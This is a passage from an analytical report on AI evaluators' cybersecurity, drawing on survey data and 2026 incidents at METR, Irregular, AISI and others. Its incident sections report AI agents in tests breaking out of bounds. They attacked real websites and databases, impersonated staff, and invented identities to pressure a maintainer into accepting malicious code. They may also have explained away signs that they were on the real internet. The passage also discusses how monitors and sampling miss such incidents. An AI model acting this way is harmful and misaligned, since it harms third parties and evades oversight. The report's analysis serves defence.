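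The bigger problem with this comparison is that most charities are tiny. DSIT found breach rates of 22 per cent at charities with an income below £100,000, 39 per cent at those with £100,000 to £499,999 and 57 per cent at those with £500,000 or more. For the overall rate to be 28 per cent, between about two thirds and five sixths of all charities must be in the lowest group. At 35 per cent of charities, the person most responsible for cybersecurity was a trustee. An organisation run by its trustees from their own homes has little reason to buy laptops, regardless of its donors' views on overhead.

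### Comparing like with like

Charities and businesses can't be matched exactly by size, because DSIT groups businesses by staff and charities by income. Its highest-income group of charities starts at £500,000 a year, which would pay for 12 people at £40,000 each if the charity spent money on nothing else. The smallest charities in this group are therefore about the size of a small business, and the group has no upper limit. The table lists these 335 charities between 507 small businesses and 296 medium ones.

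| | Small businesses (10–49 staff) | Charities with £500,000 or more | Medium businesses (50–249 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack | 46% | 57% | 65% |
| Trained staff in cybersecurity in the past year | 33% | 49% | 54% |
| Reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| Had controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | – | 44% | 51% |
| Had a formal incident response plan | – | 49% | 57% |
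| Had a formal cybersecurity strategy | – | 44% | 57% |

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as firewalls and prompt updates.

The larger charities trained staff and checked suppliers more often than small businesses did. Against medium businesses they are level or somewhat behind. So whether charities have weaker security depends on which businesses one thinks they resemble. The margin of error for medium businesses is about six points either way, and for these charities it should be similar, so the gaps of seven and eight points could be due to chance. The 13-point gap in strategies is harder to dismiss. (The UK's statistics regulator, in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), found the figures clear and insightful but wanted their uncertainty explained better.)

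An organisation's size has a much larger effect than any of this. Only 21 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten staff had a formal incident response plan, compared with 76 per cent of those with 250 or more.

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows larger organisations over several years, is a closer match. In summer 2025 it covered 521 businesses, nearly all with at least 50 staff, and 273 charities with incomes above £1m.

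| | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| A risk register that covers cybersecurity | 64% | 78% |
| A risk assessment in the past year | 71% | 70% |
| Adherence to Cyber Essentials | 30% | 28% |
| An incident response plan | 69% | 60% |
| Security monitoring tools | 67% | 56% |
| An audit of security weaknesses in the past year | 60% | 49% |
| Investment in threat intelligence (information about attackers) | 44% | 33% |
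| A board member who oversees cybersecurity | 67% | 51% |

Of the survey evidence, this best supports the funding explanation. The charities did at least as well as the businesses at writing down risks, but were 11 points behind on each of the three things that an organisation usually has to buy. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the charities had competent staff but little money.

This comparison is limited evidence for two reasons. The widest gap in the table is in board oversight, which takes trustees' time but no money. Also, a charity with an income of £1m might employ 20 people, so some of these charities were probably smaller than nearly all of the businesses. Security improves steeply with size, so that difference alone could account for a good part of an 11-point gap.

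### Too little money, or too many conditions?

Even a real gap in spending wouldn't show that restrictions cause it, since a charity's donors may give too little. The published results of both surveys group charities only by income, if at all, and not by how much of that income donors have restricted.

In the longitudinal survey, 13 per cent of charities said their cybersecurity budget was insufficient and left them exposed or might do so, compared with 7 per cent of businesses. Yet 84 per cent of charities said their budget covered at least their main priorities, and similar shares of charities and businesses had increased their budget in the past year (36 and 37 per cent). Twenty-one per cent of charities and 22 per cent of businesses said security was harder to justify than other spending.

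The last two figures are evidence against the idea that charities are especially biased against security. They aren't evidence against the whole funding explanation, because grant terms can block spending that a director finds easy to justify. Asking people whether their own budget is big enough can also mislead, because someone who doesn't know what an attacker could do may be content with very little.

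DSIT asked organisations without cyber insurance why they had none. Among both charities and businesses, 34 per cent said it wasn't a budgetary priority, while 16 per cent of charities and 19 per cent of businesses said it was too expensive. Insurance is only one purchase, but donors would presumably class it as overhead.

In interviews, charities complained about money more specifically. One said that when people ask questions after a breach, its staff answer, "We weren't given the funding for it at the time." This is the closest evidence in either survey for the claim that restricted funding weakens security, although the speaker didn't say whether a donor had refused to pay for security or the charity had never asked. In the UK government survey, a social care charity said it worked on very slim margins and was always looking for free tools, but this reflects a general lack of money rather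 than conditions on grants.

Free help often goes unused. Among those that had heard of the government's security guidance, 51 per cent of charities and 46 per cent of businesses had done nothing in response. Only 17 per cent of charities knew of the free guide written for small charities. It isn't clear that more money would make organisations more likely to know about this guidance or act on it.

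Experience of an attack seems to change behaviour more than advice does. The longitudinal survey compared how often organisations gained all five Cyber Essentials controls between two interviews with how often others lost them. Among organisations that had had no incident by the first interview, gains were only 1.1 times as common as losses. Among those that had suffered some harm from an incident, gains were 2.5 times as common. A breach doesn't change the terms of a charity's existing grants, so if charities responded like this, many of them must have been able to improve their security before the breach. But these figures combine charities with businesses, and a breach might also persuade a reluctant donor to pay for security.

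A small average gap between charities and businesses could also hide a large effect on some charities. Suppose a third of charities depend on restricted grants, and the restrictions make them 15 points less likely to have monitoring tools. The average gap would be five points, which a survey of 273 charities would probably miss. AI safety nonprofits get most of their money from large grants, so they would be in the affected third. To test this, a survey would have to compare charities of the same size and income but with different shares of restricted money, and neither government survey does so.

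### Nobody to do the work

Surveys that cover only nonprofits can show who looks after security, but not whether businesses would do better. NetHope, a group of international aid organisations, surveyed 30 of its members in 2025. According to CommBox's *2025 State of Humanitarian and Development Cybersecurity Report*, a library entry for the results, 53 per cent reported a breach or other serious data incident, down from 65 per cent in 2024. The 2025 figure represents 16 organisations, so three or four different answers would have removed most of the fall. The fall could also reflect worse detection.

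An American study of nonprofits in Washington State was published in April 2026. *State forum spotlights cybersecurity challenges facing nonprofits*, from the state's technology agency, WaTech, describes organisations that face significant risks with limited resources. According to what appears to be an automated summary of the findings on Citizen Portal, 64 per cent had no full-time IT or cybersecurity staff, and there was about one IT employee for every 96 staff. More than 65 per cent had turned on some form of multi-factor authentication for their common file-sharing and collaboration tools, but roughly half had no incident response plan.

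That combination makes sense if staff time is scarce. Common office software already includes a second login step, and an office manager can switch it on in an afternoon. A response plan is free, but someone has to write it, persuade colleagues to read it and rehearse it. At an organisation with no IT employee, nobody is responsible for doing this. A grant that doesn't cover shared staff could cause this problem, but so could a director who would rather hire another caseworker.

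### How far the surveys apply to AI evaluators

AI evaluators are unusual charities. METR has a few dozen staff, which would put it near the border between a small and a medium business, but its 2024 revenue was about 20 times the £500,000 threshold for DSIT's highest income group of charities. Complaints from a social care charity on slim margins are therefore weak evidence about an organisation like METR.

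Evaluators also employ technical people, which probably helps. The nearest comparison in DSIT's survey is with information and communication businesses. Of these, 49 per cent had a formal incident response plan and 51 per cent had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, against 25 and 31 per cent of all businesses. They also identified more breaches and attacks than any other sector (63 per cent), but their rate of cyber crime, a narrower measure that leaves out many failed attacks, was close to average at 22 per cent. This could be because technical firms are better at noticing attacks, or because they attract more of them and stop them. The figures are rough, as the sample included only 81 such firms. Evaluators may also benefit less from their technical staff than these firms do, because a researcher who can train a neural network may never have managed a company's laptops.

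The difference in attackers is more serious. Among charities that had identified a breach or attack, the median cost of the worst one was £0. Only about 1 per cent of the 422 that answered, or around four charities, had lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property. The survey therefore has almost no data on the losses that matter most at an evaluator, and its cost estimates leave out external losses. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop the most common attacks, and an evaluator could have every protection in the tables above and still be an easy target for someone who wanted a particular unreleased model.

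Ordinary criminals sometimes go to such trouble. A large travel company told interviewers about a phone fraud in which the attackers researched one employee for 12 months and nearly stole half a million pounds. Access to a model that can find software flaws might be worth at least as much effort.

A professional firm that keeps its clients' secrets may be a better model for an evaluator than the average charity. One medium-sized accountancy and tax business reported in the longitudinal survey that it had spent £300,000 on five-year contracts for monitoring, firewalls and antivirus software, or £60,000 a year. Many charities could never afford that, but FAR.AI could easily have paid it out of its 2024 surplus. It would also have needed someone to read the alerts.

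## METR's security and its two incidents of 2026

METR is the best-documented nonprofit evaluator. It has published a description of its safeguards, an auditor's report and an account of two attacks, including what it changed afterwards. Nearly all of this evidence comes from METR itself. METR showed the account of the attacks to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response.

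### Four categories of data

METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

| Category | Information | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that anyone can read | – |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include a hidden chain of thought | Keys to unreleased models, to hidden chains of thought or to models without their usual safeguards |
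| Highly sensitive information | Developers' trade secrets, plans and internal incidents | – |

METR puts strict barriers around the last two categories and tries not to slow researchers down when they work with the first two. This is a reasonable use of limited staff time, because a thief with a key to a public model gets only what any customer could buy. But it works only if people categorise everything correctly.

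### The controls of February 2026

METR described its controls in February, a few weeks before the first attack. Its confidentiality policy has six levels, and staff mark documents and chat channels with the level that applies. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries shown on screens outside meeting rooms, or bets on prediction markets about things employees may know from work.

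METR also required phishing-resistant login, restricted most services to approved devices and controlled which programs could run on its computers. It collected logs from most of its platforms in one place, used automated rules to check them for signs of an intruder, and passed any alert not dealt with in 12 hours to someone else. Outside experts advised on security, and METR arranged tests and audits at least once a year.

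METR was far ahead of the average charity, since only 19 per cent of the British charities in DSIT's survey had any security monitoring tools. Several of these protections cost money and serve the whole organisation, so METR was already paying for the kind of security that restricted grants tend not to cover. This counts against the simplest version of the funding explanation.

### What the auditor certified

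METR's SOC 2 Type I report is an auditor's opinion under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, although METR calls it a certification. A Type I report covers the design of an organisation's controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) describes the organisation's security controls as of 1 August 2025. The audit firm, Insight Assurance, found the controls suitably designed to provide reasonable assurance of security "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but did not test whether they did.

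The audit was also limited to METR's evaluation platform. It left out Amazon's own controls over the servers METR rents, the sandboxes where METR's engineers try things out, and accounts not used for production. An outside company reading the report could reasonably conclude that METR had a sensible plan for protecting its main platform, but would learn very little about a server that a researcher had set up separately.

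In the same document, METR describes a staff of about 30 with roles in research, engineering, policy, operations and leadership, but none in security. A written policy assigned responsibility for security, and the IT and engineering team monitored the systems. METR's board was briefed on cybersecurity at least once a year, and METR states that the board's members had enough expertise to oversee it. That would make the board better equipped to oversee security than those in *Inexpert Supervision*, though an audit of design can't show whether the directors asked good questions.

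### March: a key on a researcher's own server

In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. According to METR, the researcher had no access to the two sensitive categories, but the server held a METR key to public models. The researcher had meant the server to be reachable from the internet only through a login. AI had written much of the program that ran on it, and a flaw in that program silently switched the login off.

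The server stayed open for several days. An attacker found it, took the key and used it for three weeks. The stolen use would have cost about $600,000 at the developer's prices. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so this figure is their commercial value and not a direct financial loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The developer lost what it spent on the computing, plus any sales it would otherwise have made to the thief.

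METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its evaluations use so many tokens, and produce so many spurious errors, that staff were used to seeing strange messages about usage limits.
- Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that developers had refused because METR had exceeded a limit.
- METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time nobody could set a limit on a key of this type.

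The monitoring that METR had described in February probably couldn't help much, because a researcher's personal server presumably sent no logs to METR.

Once staff realised that the extra use wasn't part of an evaluation, METR traced it to the server, cut off the researcher's access, replaced the keys and told the developer. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR concluded that the attacker had taken only the one key. It then clarified its rules on putting METR's keys or data on other people's equipment, and introduced a formal security review for researchers who want to put an application online.

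### Credits without a bill

The restriction on in-kind credits didn't cause the problem in March, though such credits are in one sense the most restricted gift an evaluator can receive, since they can only be used to run a model. A cash grant that could only be spent on the same tokens would also have been restricted, but METR would still have received bills.

Bills can reveal a theft, because a prepaid balance eventually runs out and an invoice shows the total to somebody who didn't run the experiments. An organisation that pays also has a stronger reason to check. If METR had been charged the full $600,000, the loss would have equalled about 7 per cent of its 2024 spending.

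Some of these protections are better than others. If METR had kept a prepaid balance of $100,000 and the thief had spent $29,000 a day, the balance would have run out in about three and a half days, or sooner with METR's own use. A monthly invoice would have been much less useful, because the theft took three weeks and could have ended before the invoice arrived. An automatic limit therefore matters more than who pays, and a developer could put one on free credits at little cost.

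The theory of external loss fits this part of the incident well. Theft of the credits would cost the developer more than it would cost METR, so METR had less reason to watch them closely. But this doesn't show that METR was careless because the loss would fall on someone else, since its other two reasons, the noisy errors and the incomplete dashboard, could equally have hidden a theft from a paid account.

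METR has since added spending alerts "where possible". An alert is weaker than a limit because someone has to notice it, and METR's staff had already learned to ignore messages that usually meant nothing. METR says it has also worked to remove uninformative alerts, which is probably just as important.

### May: sensitive data in the wrong database

In early May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it. METR thought the hackers wanted money and might have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and sent its staff phishing messages. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) notes that nobody has linked either attack to a known group.

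Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool on the website where it publishes transcripts. The tool returned only public data by default, but a bug also gave access to unpublished results. Those results were supposed to come only from models in the generic category, but some data from sensitive models had got into the database by mistake.

METR learned of the bug from an independent security researcher, whom it paid a reward. It had already taken the tool offline once, soon after an earlier tip, and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing before METR knew about the campaign and did not try it again after METR restored it.

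METR believes that the attackers took no sensitive data. To do so, they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, work out which transcripts were sensitive and download them without causing a single error message, which seems unlikely. However, this conclusion depends on METR's records of what the attackers did, and METR has since extended its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier records may have had gaps. METR doesn't say how long the tool was exposed. It seems that the attackers could have accessed sensitive material but probably didn't take any.

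This incident was an accidental exposure of evaluation results, one of the two risks that Hurel and colleagues rated high for an evaluator like METR. METR had listed a segmented network among its controls as of August 2025, and its auditor had accepted the design, but in May 2026 the public website was evidently still connected to internal data. METR now runs its public applications in a separate environment so that a mistake on the website can't expose internal data.

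After the tip, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. This must have interrupted research. An organisation that cared only about its own losses, or that always put research first, would have acted more slowly.

### Which explanation fits?

The two incidents involved at least seven separate failures, and they don't all have the same cause.

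| Failure | What might have prevented it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher kept a METR key on a personal server | A clear rule | Lack of attention |
| The login on that server failed | A security review before it went online | Lack of attention, or too few staff |
| Nobody noticed the theft for three weeks | Fewer false alarms and someone whose job was to watch | Too few staff, or lack of attention |
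| The free credits had no ceiling | A limit offered by the developer | The form of the gift, and external loss |
| The public website led to internal data | Separate systems | Too little engineering time |
| Sensitive data was in the wrong database | A check on what went into it | Lack of attention, or external loss |
| METR put the query tool back with the bug still in it | A review before it went back | Lack of attention, or haste |

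If a tight budget were the cause, the missing safeguards should mostly have been expensive ones, but only monitoring for intruders and separating the systems are expensive. The others are cheap, but somebody has to find the time to write the rule or carry out the review. At an organisation with no security staff, that person is usually an engineer with a lot of other work.

METR's *Chief Information Security Officer*, a job advertisement that appears to date from September, supports this interpretation. METR wanted the new chief to bring together security work that was "spread across teams" and to fill gaps that "currently have no owner". The job in another METR advertisement, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, includes fixing a backlog of known vulnerabilities. Most organisations that write software have such a backlog, but it means METR had found some flaws faster than it could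 fix them.

METR therefore had too few people working on security. For the funding explanation to hold, the reason must be that it couldn't pay for more. METR knew it might be attacked, since one of the challenges it set AI agents for its *Frontier Risk Report* was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Yet it had no dedicated security team, perhaps because it lacked the money or because it believed its engineers were managing well enough.

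METR doesn't blame donors, grant terms or a lack of funds for any of the seven failures. This is only weak evidence against the funding explanation, since a charity that depends on donations has good reason not to criticise its donors in public.

### Was the money there before?

METR spent more on security soon after the attacks. By 30 July it had hired a security lead, bought more help from Calif, and paid Calif to test its defences by attacking them. It had also closed old systems it no longer needed, shortened the life of its keys and passwords, and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. By the time of the September advertisement, security was "becoming its own dedicated team".

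METR offered its security chief between $402,048 and $578,583 a year, and the engineer between $328,000 and $579,000. Together, the two salaries would come to about $730,000 to $1.16m before benefits, or 9 to 14 per cent of METR's 2024 spending. The earlier invented budget included $200,000 for a security engineer, so it understates how much an evaluator in Berkeley may have to pay.

Even so, METR's surplus for 2024 alone would have paid for both posts for four and a half to seven and a half years. If grant terms had prevented METR from spending money on security, it would have had to persuade its donors to change them or find new donors. There is no public sign that it did either. In its progress report for March to June, METR thanks donors for making new hires possible but mentions neither incident, and it made the incidents public only on 31 August. It may have told its largest donors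 privately.

The most natural explanation is that METR already had money it could redirect, and the attacks changed how it chose to spend it. In the UK government's longitudinal survey, too, organisations harmed by an incident were the most likely to improve their protections.

This evidence has some weaknesses. METR's published accounts stop at 2024, when an unknown share of its balance was unrestricted, and the money it had in the summer of 2026 may have arrived only that spring. The search for a security lead could also have begun before March, because senior hires often take months. METR may also have paid for the extra security by hiring fewer researchers. In that case its budget was tight, but because it had too little money overall rather than because of restrictions on how it could spend it. Barnes, METR's founder, has described fundraising as a partial constraint on hiring, which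 is consistent with this.

A restriction that an organisation can get around in an emergency might still have discouraged it from spending on security beforehand. For example, a director might find it easier to ask a donor's permission to move money after a theft than before one. METR's published accounts don't show whether anyone asked for a security post in 2025, or what answer they got. Internal budget requests from that year would be far better evidence of that effect than the speed of the later hiring.

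### flyingpenguin's critique

The harshest published criticism of METR's security is flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post about an advertisement for a job in digital forensics and incident response (DFIR), the work of finding out what happened in a breach. The post goes through the advertisement line by line, arguing that an organisation that failed to notice $600,000 of stolen use for three weeks is in no position to investigate other people's breaches. Much of the rest is about METR's investigation at OpenAI, not its own security.

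flyingpenguin ridicules the salary range, $402,048 to $578,583, and has the figures right. They appear in a job-board copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. But the job is mainly to investigate incidents inside AI companies, for up to several weeks at a time. Testing METR's own defences is mentioned only as something the person might also do. The salary therefore belongs mostly to METR's research and can't be counted as spending on its own security. It is the same range that METR offered its security chief, so METR does not appear to pay its head of security less than a specialist researcher.

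The blog post also dates the advertisement to the week METR disclosed the attacks, but a job board seems to have listed it by 27 August, four days before the disclosure and in the previous week. The difference in dates matters little, because METR had known about both attacks for months.

A more serious claim is that METR already had the security software listed in the advertisement while the thief was using its key, and that nobody read the output. METR's 2025 audit report named different products from those in the advertisement for protecting laptops and configuring servers, so some of the listed software was probably added after August 2025, and some may have been added after the theft. Much of it would not have monitored a researcher's personal server anyway. The complaint about ignored warnings is fairer, since METR admits that its staff had become used to errors about usage limits.

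flyingpenguin describes METR as blind to $600,000 "leaving its own account", which is misleading because no money left METR. But the post also connects the unnoticed theft with the fact that the tokens were free, and here the critic and METR agree. They disagree about what the credits imply for METR's independence. flyingpenguin objects to an organisation claiming that AI companies don't pay it while it accepts credits worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR discloses both facts together on its website.

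The outsider's discovery of the May bug was another embarrassment for METR, as the blog post suggests, because METR had already taken the same tool offline and put it back without noticing the bug. But paying outsiders for such reports is common practice in security, and a researcher who expects a reward and a polite reply is more likely to report a flaw than to sell it. Paying for reports is also one of the cheapest ways for a small organisation to get expert attention.

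### Apollo Research and Goodfire

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives a shorter account of a similar approach. Apollo limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, and gives every new project its highest level of privacy until somebody makes a case for lowering it. In November 2025 it was working towards a SOC 2 Type II report and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The post describes no security incidents, but Apollo may still have had some.

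Apollo is a useful comparison because it is funded differently. It generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, while METR takes no money from them. Apollo also now has investors, and its early grants from Coefficient Giving were among the most flexible in the field. If restricted grants were the main reason for METR's lack of security staff, Apollo should have hired some much sooner.

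Restricted philanthropic funding doesn't seem to have weakened METR's security. Apollo Research's 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Security Engineer*, describes the role as the "first dedicated security hire at Apollo". The person hired would build the security programme from scratch, report to the chief executive and also run the organisation's everyday IT. So both METR and Apollo spent their early years without a security specialist. Their sources of income were very different, but both were small, young and full of people who wanted to do research.

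Fees and flexible grants may still have helped Apollo in ways that wouldn't show in a job advertisement. Apollo might have hired contractors who protected it well, as METR did with Calif. Two organisations are also too few to separate the effect of funding from the effects of size or the founders' habits.

According to the advertisement, Apollo wanted better security to keep the trust of the AI companies it works with. The new engineer would deal directly with those companies' security teams, and Apollo would seek certification "as needed to meet partner requirements". This supports the argument that fear of losing access gives evaluators a strong reason to invest in security. It also means developers can improve evaluators' security simply by asking for more, though an evaluator that charges fees can pass on the cost and METR can't.

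Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports a stronger audit result than either evaluator had announced. The auditor identified no exceptions, meaning that no control failed its test. Goodfire is an AI research company that sells access to a platform, and customers often ask software suppliers for such a report, so it had a commercial reason to get one. METR's experience is a reason not to read too much into the result, because even a Type II audit would not have covered a personal server outside its scope.

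Comparisons like these also favour organisations that publish less. Suppose two evaluators each suffer ten incidents and notice half of them. If one publishes everything it notices and the other publishes one in five, the first will have five incidents on the public record and the second will have one. METR could have kept quiet about both attacks, and its public record would then have consisted of a long list of controls and a favourable audit.

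## Incidents at evaluators and contractors funded in other ways

Apollo Research, which charges fees, had no security specialist in its early years, and neither did METR, which relied on donations. Several incidents in 2026 involved a private firm, a government institute, a public benefit corporation and a developer's contractor, none of which is known to depend on restricted grants. Most of these incidents were containment failures, which are less direct evidence than intrusions about whether restricted funding weakens security, because a project grant can pay for containment.

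### Irregular's open connection

Irregular tests models for developers that its *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls customers, so fees pay for this work. In the tests that went wrong, Irregular had access to models before their release. Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks.

One test simulated a medium-sized company with a malicious employee who wanted data from its main database. Irregular had left an internet connection open by mistake. Its engineers normally check an invented company name against real ones, but this time they missed a little-known website with the same name. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they attacked the real site.

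EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) gathers what four developers have disclosed or confirmed about tests at Irregular:

| Developer | Date of the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in January, three others found in July | Four incidents. In one, a model reached a database with hundreds of rows. In another, 15 real systems ran a malicious package that was public for about an hour |
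| Google | May | A Gemini model reached systems at three companies |
| Meta | Early July | A model got into a website, read information and changed its database |
| OpenAI | – | A model exploited a real website |

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and that it fixed the problem the same day. Such a quick repair can't have cost much, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the open connection.

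Lahav also mentioned time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read a batch of 5,000. More staff could share the reading, but the engineers would still have no extra time to check the set-up before the tests began. A charity testing the same model before the same launch would have the same deadline, whoever funded it.

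Automatic monitoring is also difficult, partly because incidents are rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. A monitor that caught every real incident and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless runs would still raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. The real ratio is probably worse, because the models are supposed to be attacking something, and Irregular reports that existing tools flag most of their legitimate attacks.

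The earliest known case dates from January, and nobody seems to have noticed the problem until July. Anthropic began reviewing its records only after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, and Anthropic added the January case in September. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July.

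The harm fell mainly on the owners of the real websites, who had intruders in their databases. Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Because the loss fell on third parties, Irregular had less reason to guard against it than against a leak of its customers' secrets. It still had something to lose, because Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, though it had resumed them by the end of August.

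### What Anthropic failed to watch

Anthropic could have caught the problem sooner, and it was not short of money. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. But the push left out evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

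Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally had software check a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss incidents this rare. If each of the three incidents found in July had affected a single run, a random 10 per cent sample would have had only a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Two well-resourced organisations therefore missed the same open connection. Each may have relied on the other. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, which was Irregular's job, and it had told its model that there was no internet access. Irregular now wants a clearer way to agree each test's set-up with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". A bigger budget at either organisation wouldn't necessarily have prompted anyone to ask whether the environment was sealed.

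Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The costs in this table are rough guesses:

| Practice | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Give the model no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation | A little staff time |
| Look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, under close supervision | Skilled staff time and model use |
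| Confirm that the challenge is solvable in principle | Staff time |
| Tell the model in every prompt what is off limits | Almost nothing |
| Monitor each run and stop it if the model goes outside those limits | Engineering, model use and someone to answer alerts |

An evaluator could charge nearly all of this to the test itself, as long as it thought to put it in the budget.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how much the models were to blame. Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site had poor security and most frontier models could have broken into it. Anthropic faults its models because they may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and because they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Irregular has a commercial reason to avoid criticising its customers' models, but Anthropic's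 investigation was still preliminary. If Anthropic is right, better-behaved models would have done less harm even with the connection open, so the incidents are a less reliable measure of an evaluator's security.

### The AI Security Institute's July tests

Taxpayers fund AISI through its parent department, so donors' views on overhead can't explain the incident it reported on 4 August. AISI had access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their cyber filters switched off. It was testing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks.

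In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects, and it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented something worse.

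The activity lasted up to three days, between 25 and 28 July, before AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Irregular's open connection had lasted for months. The difference suggests that a shared security team is valuable even when the failure occurs inside one project. If restricted grants left a charity without such a team, they could prolong an incident without having caused it.

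AISI's account of what went wrong is mostly about judgement:

- It had decided with earlier models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.
- It did not tell the agents to leave real people and systems alone.
- Some of the prompts contained errors that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

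Only the last of these would have cost much to fix. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it evidently had the skill and means to use them here.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. About two months after the incident, it could resume most of its evaluation work. Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's own security experts. A small charity in the same position would probably have to hire consultants, as METR did after its attacks, and the pause might endanger grants that required results by a set date.

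Public money has its own constraints. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that AISI pays less than the private sector, although they credit it with bringing top technical people into government. They also note that AISI has no legal power to demand access to models and depends on developers' goodwill. AISI therefore has much the same reason as a charity to fear a security failure.

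### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a nonprofit, for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intended. The events involved Trajectory Labs, PBC.

Trajectory Labs is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Apollo Research now is. That doesn't settle who paid for the evaluation, because such a company can take investment, charge fees and receive grants. A job advertisement, Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer*, describes a security startup that works with leading AI companies and tests their products. If this is the same company, developers' fees probably provide much of its income. (An AI safety office in Toronto also uses the name and may be unrelated.)

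A containment failure can also make security more expensive for another organisation, as Epoch AI's experience shows. A charity that publishes data about AI now has to defend its website against agents that someone else is testing, and its donors may have to pay for that defence even if the charity never handles an unreleased model.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

The clearest intrusion in this group was into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 companies because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat got access to it on the day Anthropic announced it (cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

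One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic. According to Bloomberg, the group used that person's access and guessed where to find the model, using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup that helps to train AI. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It did not name the vendor, but Anthropic's payments presumably covered the vendor's work.

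The group was able to use the model but was not reported to have copied its weights, so Anthropic could in principle end the access. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story, up to three weeks after getting in, and Anthropic may have learned of the intrusion from the journalists. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Tighter limits on access to the model might have prevented the intrusion. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. He was guessing, though a government could certainly recruit a contractor too.

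Anthropic had also revealed the model's existence earlier by leaving details about it in a publicly accessible database, so a large budget evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. METR, with a small fraction of Anthropic's money, made a similar one in May when it left a database tool exposed.

### LLaMA in 2023

The LLaMA leak is the only case here in which model weights became public. They were on BitTorrent about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers in February 2023.

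Somebody with permission to use the LLaMA weights seems to have passed them on, and whoever uploaded the files probably did so on purpose. The leak was therefore not an intrusion or a containment failure, and "accidental exposure" describes it poorly. Members of the public noticed almost at once, and Meta could not get the weights back. The harm is harder to judge, but Meta presumably didn't consider the leak a disaster, since it released the weights of LLaMA's successor to the public that July.

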